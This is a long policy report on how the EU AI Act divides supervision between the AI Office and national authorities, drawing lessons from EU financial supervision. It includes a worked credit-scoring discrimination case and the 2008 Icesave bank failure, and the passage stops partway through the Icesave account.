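# Lessons from European financial supervision for overseeing general-purpose AI

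## How the EU divides supervision in finance and in AI

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. To enforce it, the European Commission supervises some companies, authorities in each of the 27 member states supervise others, and industry supervisors, such as those for banking, oversee AI in the firms they already supervise.

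This division is hardest to manage for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The European Commission describes them as the basis for a range of further AI systems, in Europe and worldwide. The same model can be used in a bank's loan software, a recruiter's tool for sorting CVs and a hospital's appointment line. This raises the question of who checks a model that is used in thousands of products, in every industry and country.

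Financial supervisors have faced a version of this question for decades. Banks, insurers and brokers sell across borders under common EU rules, and the EU has tried several ways of dividing their supervision, some of which failed at great cost. Paech and Cohen (2026) found substantial structural parallels between finance and digital markets in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD. In both, they write, supervisors know less than the firms they watch and struggle to recognise risks that spread, and some of these difficulties are worse in the digital economy. LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026) reports Paech's argument that digital regulators now face the same problems that overwhelmed financial supervisors before 2008. This is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the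 institutions in the two fields are.

### Rules, supervision, models and systems

Rules set out what a firm must do. Supervisors check whether the firm does it and act if it does not, by requesting documents, testing products, visiting offices, ordering corrections and imposing fines. A single EU rule can be enforced in 27 different ways, because the 27 national authorities differ in staff, budget and willingness to act against a large local employer. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) states that "regulation is nothing without enforcement". The banks that collapsed in 2008 were also subject to common European rules. In finance, officials use guidelines, peer reviews and similar tools to push national supervisors to apply the same rules in the same way, an effort they call supervisory convergence.

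The AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. A system is the product or service that people use, with or without a general-purpose model inside it. A language model can lead to someone being refused a loan only once it is built into a system, such as a credit-scoring program. The company that develops a model or a system and puts it on the market is its provider, and a company that uses a system in its own work is a deployer. One loan decision can therefore involve three companies: the provider of the model, the software firm that built the credit-scoring system on it, and the bank that deploys the system.

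For AI systems, the duties depend on the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk: practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, including credit scoring and CV sorting; uses with limited risk; and everything else. Nobody can sort a general-purpose model this way, since its provider does not know what customers will build with it, so the duties on models depend on the model itself. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and that providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

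"Systemic risk" has different meanings in finance and in the AI Act. In finance, it means that trouble at one firm spreads through the whole system, as when one bank's failure drains the others of cash. In the Act, it means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not anything spreads from company to company. The Act presumes such a risk once a provider has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train a model, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. In 2024, Novelli and colleagues thought the threshold was already becoming outdated because smaller models kept getting more capable, and they expected providers below it to challenge designation in court.

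### Three designs for supervising across borders

Under home-country supervision, the authority of the country where a firm is licensed (the home authority) also supervises the firm's business elsewhere. The firm holds a passport, the right to sell its services in all the other member states without a new licence, and the authorities there (the host authorities) rely largely on the home authority's work. For example, Landsbanki collected British and Dutch savings under the name Icesave until it failed in 2008, with Iceland's authority as its home supervisor. (Iceland is outside the EU but applies its single-market rules.) The arrangement is cheap for firms and lets one authority see the whole business. Its weakness is that the home authority answers to one country's voters, while the people who stand to lose money may live in another.

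In a network, national authorities keep the power to decide, and an EU body coordinates them. For example, national securities supervisors authorise investment funds, while the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) checks that these supervisors apply the rules consistently. National authorities know the local language, courts and firms, which is very useful in an investigation. But a network can be slow, and its coordinator often depends on the votes of the authorities whose work it is supposed to correct.

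Under direct supervision, an EU body supervises the firm itself. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. One team can then follow a cross-border firm as a whole, without a finance ministry seeking to protect a national champion. However, the EU has to recruit and pay a large specialist staff, and the supervisor is further from local markets.

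Real arrangements mix these designs. Banks under the ECB still hold passports, and the ECB's inspection teams include national staff. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, points out that data protection is also a mixture, because national authorities enforce the rules but must cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", led by the authority of the country where the company has its main European base.

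The EU supervises AI models directly but leaves most AI systems to a network of national authorities. Marcelin calls this a hybrid and cites researchers who think the decentralised part still dominates and expect uneven enforcement as a result. Supervision became somewhat more centralised in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, widened the Commission's competence over AI systems.

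### Who supervises finance

National authorities carry out most daily supervision. Germany's BaFin, for instance, licenses insurers and investment firms, inspects them and the country's smaller banks, and can fine any of them or restrict their business. Some countries have one authority for all of finance, while others have separate authorities for banks and securities markets, or for the safety of firms and the protection of their customers.

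In 2011 the EU set up three European Supervisory Authorities above the national supervisors: the European Banking Authority (EBA), ESMA for securities markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). They draft detailed technical standards, which the Commission then adopts as law. They also issue guidelines, and a national supervisor that does not intend to follow one has to give its reasons. In limited circumstances, such as a dispute between two national supervisors, they can make decisions that bind a national authority. The heads of the national supervisors hold the votes on each agency's main board, which partly explains why the agencies have seldom used their strongest powers. ESMA also directly supervises a few kinds of firm, including credit rating agencies.

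The ECB's powers over banks go much further. Within the Single Supervisory Mechanism, which joins it with the national banking supervisors of participating states, it sets capital requirements for the largest banks, inspects them and can fine them. It also grants and withdraws the licences of smaller banks, although national authorities supervise those banks day to day. Its mandate covers the soundness of banks, but not insurers, securities markets or the fair treatment of borrowers.

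### Who supervises AI

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *Article 88*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce model providers' duties and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach by a model provider can ask the Commission to act but cannot take the case itself. The AI Office may evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A firm that builds a system on another company's model can report the model's provider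 through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Since the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises certain systems, chiefly those that a provider builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. It has powers over their providers similar to those in competition law. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data and seal rooms. It can also make a company's commitments legally binding and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day until the company complies.

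Novelli and colleagues compared three options for such an office: a department of the Commission, a separate EU agency and a combination of the two. A department gives the Commission the most control and an agency the least, and they thought the combination most likely to hold up under strain. The EU has so far chosen a department for AI, whereas in finance it gave supervision to bodies at arm's length from the Commission. The Commission also promotes investment in European AI and has its own political reasons to be strict or lenient with a large foreign company.

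The AI Board brings together one representative of each member state. A state's representative chairs it, while the AI Office runs its secretariat and attends without a vote, according to *Article 65* in the European Commission's consolidated text. The Board formally resembles the boards of the three financial agencies, but its powers are much weaker. It advises and assists, and it can support joint activities of national authorities only if the authorities concerned agree, according to *Chapter VII* as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. If two national authorities interpret the same rule differently, the Board can offer an opinion, whereas the EBA could in some cases settle the matter.

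A scientific panel provides expertise that is in short supply at the Commission and most national authorities. It consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, and one of its tasks is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks. A formal "qualified alert" needs a simple majority of the members, under *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), on SpringLex. Such an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, but the panel cannot issue orders itself.

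In each member state, at least one market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the national market. It can demand documents, evaluate systems, impose fines and have dangerous systems withdrawn. For high-risk systems, *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, entitles it to full access to the training and testing data. It can get the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to judge conformity and that tests based on the provider's documents and data have proved insufficient. A separate national body, the notifying authority, approves the independent testing organisations that examine some high-risk systems before sale.

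An exception gives sectoral supervisors a role. The national financial supervisor is by default the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI that a regulated financial firm sells or uses in direct connection with its financial services. A member state may choose another body if it ensures coordination. National authorities that check AI at banks in the Single Supervisory Mechanism should pass on to the ECB any information that may be relevant to its own work. This does not make the ECB an AI authority, even for banks that it supervises directly.

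There is a good case for using the financial supervisors. Novelli and colleagues note that banks have used machine learning for decades, and that their supervisors have had significant experience testing such models since at least the 2008 crisis. They also warn that an authority from one industry may see AI too narrowly. For Germany, they favoured a "competence centre" over a new agency, which would take years to set up. The centre would be a mixed team of lawyers and computer scientists inside an existing authority such as BaFin or the network regulator.

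### The timetable

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models signed a voluntary code of practice on assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. The amended *Article 113* and the Omnibus give the following dates.

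| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over models; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
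| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. States had to name those authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page warned that the Commission could bring a formal infringement procedure against any state that failed to do so. According to Marcelin, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026.

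As of December 2026, an authority supervises the company that provides the model inside a credit-scoring system and can fine it, but under the new dates the high-risk rules will not apply to the system itself for another year. Until then, banking, consumer and data protection law cover some of the same issues, though none of them was written for such systems.

### Product safety and bank licences

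The two fields also come from different legal traditions, which affects almost every comparison between them. The AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law, which covers things like toys, lifts and medical devices. Article 74 applies the EU's general market-surveillance regulation to AI and extends the term "product" in that regulation to include AI systems. A toy manufacturer checks its toy against the legal requirements, in some cases with the help of an independent testing body, declares that the toy conforms, and sells it throughout the Union without needing a permit from the state. The authorities usually come in afterwards, when an accident, a complaint or a spot check gives them a reason. Most high-risk AI will reach the market in the same way. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can currently be assessed by outside testing bodies, so the provider of a credit-scoring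 system assesses its own work.

A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits from the public. To get one, its founders must show that they have enough capital, a credible business plan and competent managers. Supervision then continues for as long as the bank operates. The bank reports figures at regular intervals, and the supervisor reviews its condition, adjusts its capital requirements and sends inspectors. As a last resort, the supervisor can close the bank by withdrawing its licence.

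One transitional rule in the Omnibus shows how much the two approaches differ. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules start, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without any new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule makes sense for a lift, but a bank supervisor would find it very strange, because a bank that was sound in 2026 can be insolvent in 2028 even if it is set up the same way. AI systems probably fall between the two, because the software may stay the same while the people it is used to assess and the ways customers use it change.

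General-purpose models fit neither tradition well. Their providers need no licence, but a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce the risks, which it can hardly do just once. A single authority monitors the company over time. This is closer to how banks are supervised than to how toys are, except that a bank supervisor can refuse a licence before the bank has any customers.

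These differences change what AI supervisors can learn from financial failures. When a bank collapses, investigators can go through years of reports and ask why the supervisor did not act on what it knew. A market surveillance authority may have no file on the AI system that went wrong, so it is more likely to fail because it did not know of a problem than because it hesitated to act. A bank's passport depends on the judgement of one home authority, which others can hold to account, whereas an AI system can usually be sold across the EU on its provider's own declaration, and each national authority can act against it in its own market. The weak home supervisor, a familiar problem in European finance, therefore has no exact equivalent among the authorities for AI systems. The nearest equivalents are a lenient testing body and a national authority that never checks the systems on its market.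 For models, the better comparison is between the AI Office and the ECB, although the ECB has national banking supervisors working beside it, while no national authority has the power to step in if the AI Office misses something in a model.

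## One credit-scoring system and its several supervisors

A bank wants software to help it decide who gets a consumer loan. In this software, a general-purpose model reads each applicant's bank statements and written explanations and turns them into figures, such as regular income and missed payments. A scoring program then uses the figures to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay. The model and the scoring program form one AI system, which is high-risk whoever builds it because it scores people's creditworthiness.

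Which authorities supervise the system depends on who builds it. The model's developer may sell the bank a finished scoring system, the bank may rent access to the model and build the system itself, or a software firm may build one on another company's model and sell it to banks in three countries. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no authority has handled such a case under them, and the answers have to come from the text of the Act.

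### The articles that divide the work

Three articles of the AI Act determine most of the division of supervision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act, shows them with the 2026 changes marked. Article 88 is the simplest because it reserves the supervision of model providers to the AI Office, whoever builds the scoring system. A national banking supervisor therefore cannot fine the model's developer for poor documentation, even if every bank in the country uses the model.

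Article 74(6) makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for a high-risk system if the system is directly connected with the institution's financial services. Credit scoring clearly is, but a tool that sorts the bank's job applications probably is not, so a different authority may check that tool.

Article 74(7) allows member states, as an exception, to choose another authority. It also provides that market surveillance authorities "should" pass relevant information to the ECB without delay, which is weaker than the "shall" used for most duties in the article.

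Article 75(1) sets out which systems the AI Office supervises itself. In the original Act, the AI Office could monitor a system if one provider had developed both the system and the model inside it. The version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026 makes this competence exclusive and extends it to cases where two companies in the same group developed the model and the system. It also adds the rule on very large online platforms and search engines. The legislators cited the reach of the systems concerned and the need for coherence with the Commission's existing powers over models.

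National authorities still supervise some systems, mainly where an industry already has specialised supervision. These exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. They also cover systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions. The financial exception depends on who provides the system, so it does not cover another company's product just because a bank uses it.

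The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is itself the provider or belongs to the same group. A bank that buys a scoring system from an unrelated provider therefore stays under national supervision for how it uses the system.

### Who supervises the model, the provider and the bank

If the member states keep the financial supervisor as market surveillance authority, the articles produce the following division.

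| Who builds the scoring system | Model | Provider of the system | Bank as deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | AI Office | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
| The bank, on a rented model | AI Office | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| A software firm selling in three countries | AI Office | Financial supervisor in each of the three countries | Financial supervisor of each bank's country |

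When the model's developer sells the finished system, two authorities each supervise part of the case. The AI Office can examine how the developer designed and tested the system, while the national supervisor can examine whether the bank follows the instructions, has competent staff overseeing the results and keeps the system's logs for at least six months. Before first using the system, the bank must also assess its effects on applicants' fundamental rights and send the findings to the national supervisor. The supervisor therefore has some record of each bank's scoring system before anything goes wrong, which is more than product-safety authorities usually have.

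This division can change after the sale. If the bank puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the bank the provider. The financial exception then applies, and supervision of the provider passes from the AI Office to the national supervisor. The developer must still supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give the bank technical access for testing.

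A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer, as Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* explains. One national authority can then examine the whole system apart from the model. The financial exception is unnecessary in this case, because a different company developed the model. It matters for a bank that trains a general-purpose model of its own or belongs to a group that does. (A bank that alters a rented model heavily enough may also become a model provider, and would then answer to the AI Office for the altered model.)

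A technology group might develop a model and also own a licensed bank. If the bank is the provider of the scoring system, the national financial supervisor is responsible. If the parent company is the provider, the AI Office supervises the parent. It also supervises the bank's use of the system, because the two companies belong to the same group. On this reading, the group can choose its supervisor by deciding which of its companies provides the system.

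The financial exception has another gap, because it applies to systems whose provider also developed the model but is missing from the clause on online platforms. The AI Office might therefore supervise a bank's scoring tool at the checkout of a very large online marketplace. That would depend on how closely a tool must be tied to the platform to count as "integrated" into it, which the Act does not define.

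The software firm is in the oddest position because it has no banking licence and may never have dealt with a financial supervisor. Yet Article 74(6) covers systems *used* by financial institutions, so on a natural reading the financial supervisors of all three countries are responsible for the firm's product. None of them leads the others, whereas data protection's one-stop shop has a lead authority. They can propose a joint investigation, with the AI Office coordinating, if the type of system presents a serious risk in at least two countries. Otherwise, each can examine the same software and reach its own conclusion.

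The AI Office, three financial supervisors and three data protection authorities all have some responsibility for this one product. If one of the banks is large enough, the ECB does too, making eight authorities in total.

### How a national authority learns about the model

A national authority investigating the bank's or the software firm's system may soon need to examine the model inside it, but the authority has no power over the model's developer. It can start with the company that built the system. Article 25(4) requires that company to have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. A large bank can probably negotiate a useful agreement, but a small software firm may have to accept the supplier's terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

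If the authority still cannot finish its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3), showing that it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information. The AI Office then decides what information is relevant to whether the high-risk system complies, and must supply it within 30 days. The national authority must keep the material confidential.

The AI Office may not already have the answer. It can demand documents from the model's provider and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. Thirty days is a reasonable limit for passing on a document but very short for designing and running new tests of how a model treats different groups of loan applicants. Article 75(3) also does not expressly require the AI Office to run such tests.

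Article 75(2) addresses a different problem. Suppose a loan officer pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The provider did not design the chatbot for credit scoring, but people can use it directly for that purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a general-purpose system breaks the Act, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate the system and inform the AI Board and the other national authorities. There is no deadline for the evaluation. If the chatbot's provider also developed the underlying model, the AI Office will usually have exclusive competence over that provider anyway.

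The bank may be responsible in this case too. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider normally has to help that company comply, but not if it clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A bank that ignores such a restriction could be responsible for a scoring system it cannot document.

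### A discriminatory error, from complaint to remedy

Suppose a software firm's credit-scoring system has been in use in three countries for several months. The model inside it tends to treat maternity benefit as a sign of irregular income, and the scoring program lowers the scores of applicants with irregular income. A woman in France with a steady job and no debts applies for a loan shortly after her maternity leave, and the bank refuses.

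The bank has to tell her that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make such decisions. Under Article 86, she can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. The bank may truthfully answer that her income appeared irregular. The case could first stall here, because an explanation of one refusal cannot show that the system treats mothers worse than other applicants. She would need results for many people, which only the bank and the software firm have.

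She can still complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. In France that authority should be the ACPR, which supervises banks and insurers. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle her to a decision on her own case. An authority with few staff could file her complaint and wait for more complaints before acting. If the bank suspects a risk to applicants' rights, it must inform the software firm and the authority and stop using the system. A breach of anti-discrimination law can also count as a serious incident, which the provider must report.

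The authority must evaluate the system once it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers fundamental rights. It can obtain the software firm's test data and compare the scores of applicants who have received maternity benefit with those of similar applicants who have not. The comparison may reveal the pattern without showing its cause. The fault could lie in the model's reading of the statements, the weight the scoring program gives to gaps in income, or the records the bank feeds in. To find out which, the authority may need information about the model, and the case then depends on the 30-day request to the AI Office.

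If the authority finds a breach, it can order the software firm to correct or withdraw the system, normally within 15 working days. The firm must then correct it throughout the EU, so applicants in the other two countries should also benefit. Under Article 82, the authority can require correction even if the system meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. This matters here because the firm's documentation may be in perfect order.

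The process takes longer if the firm refuses. The French authority can restrict the system in France and notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system in their markets too. If one of them objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the notification. Meanwhile, banks in the other two countries could keep using the software unless their own authorities act.

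A fault inside the model is harder to remedy. The AI Office can require the model's developer to meet its duties on documentation and copyright. It can also demand changes to one of the most advanced models if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it. A tendency to misread maternity benefit may not breach any of the developer's duties, and may be too narrow to count as a systemic risk. The software firm would then have to correct for the error in its own program or switch to another model, while other companies could keep building products on the faulty one.

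If the model's developer had also sold the scoring system, the French authority could examine only how the bank used it. The authority would have to ask the AI Office to examine the system's design, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The applicant could also complain directly to the AI Office if she knew which company had made the system.

None of these measures would get her the loan. The authorities can order a correction and impose fines, but the Act's complaint procedure does not provide for compensation or require the bank to reconsider old refusals. To obtain either, she would have to persuade the bank or go to court under anti-discrimination, consumer or data protection law.

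### The data protection authority

The scoring system processes personal data, so the national data protection authority can investigate it too. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, told members of the European Parliament that the Act leaves all the existing powers of data protection authorities intact, including over systems that are not high-risk (Wiewiórowski, 2026).

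Complaining to the data protection authority may be the better route for the refused applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies, whereas the high-risk rules are a year away. It limits decisions based solely on automated processing and allows people to claim compensation for breaches. It also lets a complainant go to court if the authority has not told her within three months how her complaint is progressing. But the authority will look mainly at whether the bank and the software firm used her data lawfully and fairly, and judging the software's general quality is outside its task.

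The AI Act gives data protection authorities a second role, as bodies that protect fundamental rights. National equality bodies can have the same role. Under Article 77, these bodies can obtain documents about a high-risk system from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or the bank where necessary. If the documents do not settle whether there was discrimination, the bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the maternity-benefit error, a test would probably be far more useful than documents. The Act requires the test "within a reasonable time", which is a vague deadline.

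It is less certain how these bodies will work with the AI Office. According to Mondaq, the data protection bodies called for a clear role for national data protection authorities in that cooperation in their joint opinion on the Omnibus proposal. Article 75, as adopted, requires the AI Office to consult the authorities involved in applying the Act "where appropriate" and does not name them. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate, has no role in enforcing the AI Act. As of March 2026, it was preparing joint guidelines with the Commission on how the Act and the GDPR fit together.

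### The warning of a turf conflict

Soon after the AI Act was agreed, the trade publication Risk.net reported policy insiders' fears that banks would be caught in a turf war. According to *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, a policy-maker thought the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's supervision of model risk, the risk that a bank loses money because its models are wrong. The ECB and other financial supervisors were already overseeing banks' use of AI as a source of model risk.

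The division of work in the amended Act avoids part of this conflict. When a bank provides its own scoring system, the financial exception limits the Commission's AI Office to supervising the model. The AI Office's work is most likely to overlap with the ECB's when the model's developer sells the finished scoring system, because the AI Office then supervises the system's design while the ECB assesses whether the bank can safely rely on it.

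In its opinion on the Omnibus proposal, the European Central Bank (2026) described a more specific problem, which is that two authorities may give a bank conflicting guidance on closely linked models. Many large banks use internal models that estimate borrowers' risk of default to calculate how much capital the bank needs. The Act does not treat these models as high-risk, but banking law requires them to play an essential role in approving loans, which links them closely to the credit-scoring models that the Act does treat as high-risk. A banking supervisor examines the internal model and a market surveillance authority examines the scoring model, most likely at different times.

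The maternity-benefit error shows how that could happen. The market surveillance authority might tell a bank to stop using its figure for irregular income because it disadvantages mothers. If the bank's internal model uses the same figure, removing it could change default estimates that the banking supervisor has already reviewed. Both authorities would be doing their jobs correctly. The ECB concedes that sharing information better would not fully solve this, since the requirements themselves may conflict.

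It also wanted the Act to exclude simple statistical methods, such as logistic regression, when banks use them for credit scoring, because people can fully explain how they reach a result. This would reduce the overlap for many older scoring models, but not for a system built on a large language model.

### The reply that the rules fit together

The EBA reached a more reassuring conclusion in a November 2025 factsheet, which compared the AI Act's requirements with EU banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. Bird & Bird report that the EBA found no significant contradictions and described the Act as complementary to the banking rules. Compliance with banking law replaces some duties under the Act, but in most cases banks have to build the new requirements into their existing procedures, and the existing rules are not always sufficient.

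The law firm Linklaters gives examples of how the AI Act's requirements match existing banking law. The Act requires a bank that deploys a high-risk system to monitor it, keep logs and report incidents. Banking law already requires banks to manage their risks, keep records and report major technology failures. The EBA saw no need for new guidelines. For 2026 and 2027, it promised to promote a common approach and cooperation between financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities, contribute to the AI Office's work and take part in the AI Board's subgroup on financial services. The European Parliament also asked for guidance and better cooperation between supervisors rather than new rules.

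The fullest defence from a supervisor comes from Beau (2025), first deputy governor of the Banque de France, in *The foundations of trustworthy AI in the financial sector*. He accepts that the Act chiefly protects fundamental rights, while financial supervision protects stability and firms' ability to keep their commitments to customers. But he argues that in practice the Act requires things that banks know well, such as sound data management, traceable decisions and protection against cyberattacks. The ACPR therefore intends to concentrate on the systems most likely to cause problems and to combine this work with its banking supervision wherever possible. In *AI Meets Financial Regulation*, Passador and Bravi (2025) are similarly hopeful about cooperation between the AI Office and the ECB, though they also see a critical need for a more cohesive approach.

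The case for complementarity is convincing for paperwork and technical controls but weaker for discrimination. Beau himself calls fairness and the explanation of opaque algorithms new challenges, and notes that banning protected characteristics from a model does not make it safe. The system that misreads maternity benefit can do so without data on an applicant's sex. Beau also says the ACPR still has to develop a method for auditing AI systems and a doctrine on fairness.

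Banks' existing controls may also be less ready than he suggests. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection. According to Linklaters, about half of the banks had set up dedicated AI policies or committees, but the ECB found only a few that had effectively adapted their data management to AI. It also saw growing risks from reliance on outside suppliers. The sample is small, but it provides evidence of what banks do, whereas the EBA compared legal texts.

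The ACPR's approach of combining the two kinds of supervision should save effort and spare banks duplicate questions, but it could leave nobody whose main job is to look for discrimination. A banking supervisor with limited staff may put the risk of a bank failure ahead of unfair loan refusals. Wiewiórowski's office, which also has two mandates, created a separate unit for its AI Act duties to keep them independent of its data protection work.

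The EBA and the ECB can both be right, because two sets of rules may be compatible even if the authorities applying them interfere with each other's work. Such interference could arise under Article 26, which treats a bank as meeting its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it complies with banking law on internal governance. The ECB supervises that governance at the largest banks. A market surveillance authority may therefore need the ECB's findings, but the Act mainly provides for information to go to the ECB.

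The European Central Bank asked for an explicit legal basis to share its findings with market surveillance authorities. It also wanted authorities outside banking supervision to have the same duty to report to it. The legislators left Article 74(7) unchanged. The EBA can encourage banking supervisors to cooperate, but that does not permit the ECB to disclose confidential findings. In a case like the French applicant's, the authority handling her complaint might be unaware that the bank barely monitors its scoring system, even though the ECB knows.

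## Icesave and Fortis, 2008: national supervisors of cross-border banks

In the autumn of 2008, two banking groups failed within days of each other. In both cases, people in other countries had depended on the judgements of one country's supervisor. Landsbanki had collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands under Icelandic supervision. Fortis was a large bank in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the three governments first rescued it together and then broke it up.

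### A branch in London

Around the start of 2006, rating agencies and analysts criticised Iceland's banks for having too few deposits compared with their lending. Iceland has few savers, so the banks looked for deposits abroad. In October 2006 Landsbanki launched Icesave, an online savings account with high interest rates, in Britain. By the end of June 2008 the accounts held about £3.6 billion, according to the Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of an inquiry that Iceland's parliament ordered into the banks' collapse.

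Landsbanki offered the Icesave accounts through its London branch, which was legally part of the Icelandic bank. It could instead have used a subsidiary, a separate company with its own British licence, and it already owned one, Heritable Bank. British rules limited how much money a subsidiary could pass to the rest of its group, whereas a branch could move savers' money more easily.

The choice also determined who supervised the accounts and who insured them. Under the passport, the branch needed no British licence. Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) was responsible for the whole bank, including the branch. If Landsbanki could not repay its savers, Iceland's deposit guarantee fund had to pay each of them up to about €20,000, the European minimum. Icelandic law required the fund to hold only 1% of the deposits it guaranteed, which might have covered the failure of a small savings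 bank but not of Landsbanki.

The British Financial Services Authority (FSA) kept only a few powers under the passport. As host authority, it was supposed to supervise the branch's liquidity, meaning whether the branch had enough cash for withdrawals, and it could intervene in how Landsbanki marketed the accounts. But it had given up the first of these powers by granting Landsbanki a concession, valid until 2011, that left liquidity to the parent bank under the FME's supervision.

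Officials in Reykjavik were not watching closely either. Icesave grew fastest in 2007, but the Special Investigation Commission found that it did not feature prominently in the Icelandic authorities' records until 2008. The central bank had stopped collecting separate figures for each branch, which one of its governors later called a bad mistake. Two governors testified that they learned only in 2008 that some of the Icesave money was going to Iceland. Landsbanki's chief executive, Sigurjón Árnason, replied that they should have realised this. He added that by 2008 there was nothing left to send, because large depositors were taking their money out of the London branch.

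In February 2008 British newspapers began asking whether Iceland's banks were safe. Savers withdrew about 20% of British Icesave deposits by April, according to Cayman Compass' *Iceland bank meltdown under microscope*, a press summary of the Icelandic inquiry. Landsbanki had discussed with the FSA moving Icesave into a subsidiary, but once the withdrawals stopped, it told the regulator that this was now only a medium- to long-term aim. On 29 May it began taking Icesave deposits in the Netherlands, again through a branch.

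Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, started its British online accounts in a branch but soon moved them to a subsidiary because the British press was questioning the Icelandic guarantee fund. On 8 October 2008, the FSA closed the subsidiary to new business and the British government transferred its online deposits to another bank, ING Direct. The Basel Committee of bank supervisors gives this account in *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). British authorities still had to finance the transfer, but they could carry it out without Iceland. A critical report on the Government of Iceland's website argues that closing the subsidiary brought down Kaupthing itself, because of conditions in the parent's loan agreements.

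### The collapse and the freezing order

On 3 October 2008 the FSA ordered Landsbanki to take steps that in practice froze the assets of its London branch, according to the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013). On 6 October the Icesave websites in both countries stopped working, and Iceland's parliament passed an emergency law that allowed the state to set up new banks. Landsbanki collapsed the next day and the FME took control of it. Over the following two weeks the FME moved Landsbanki's domestic deposits to a new bank, so customers in Iceland never lost access to their accounts. British and Dutch savers had only claims on the failed bank and on a guarantee fund that could not pay them.

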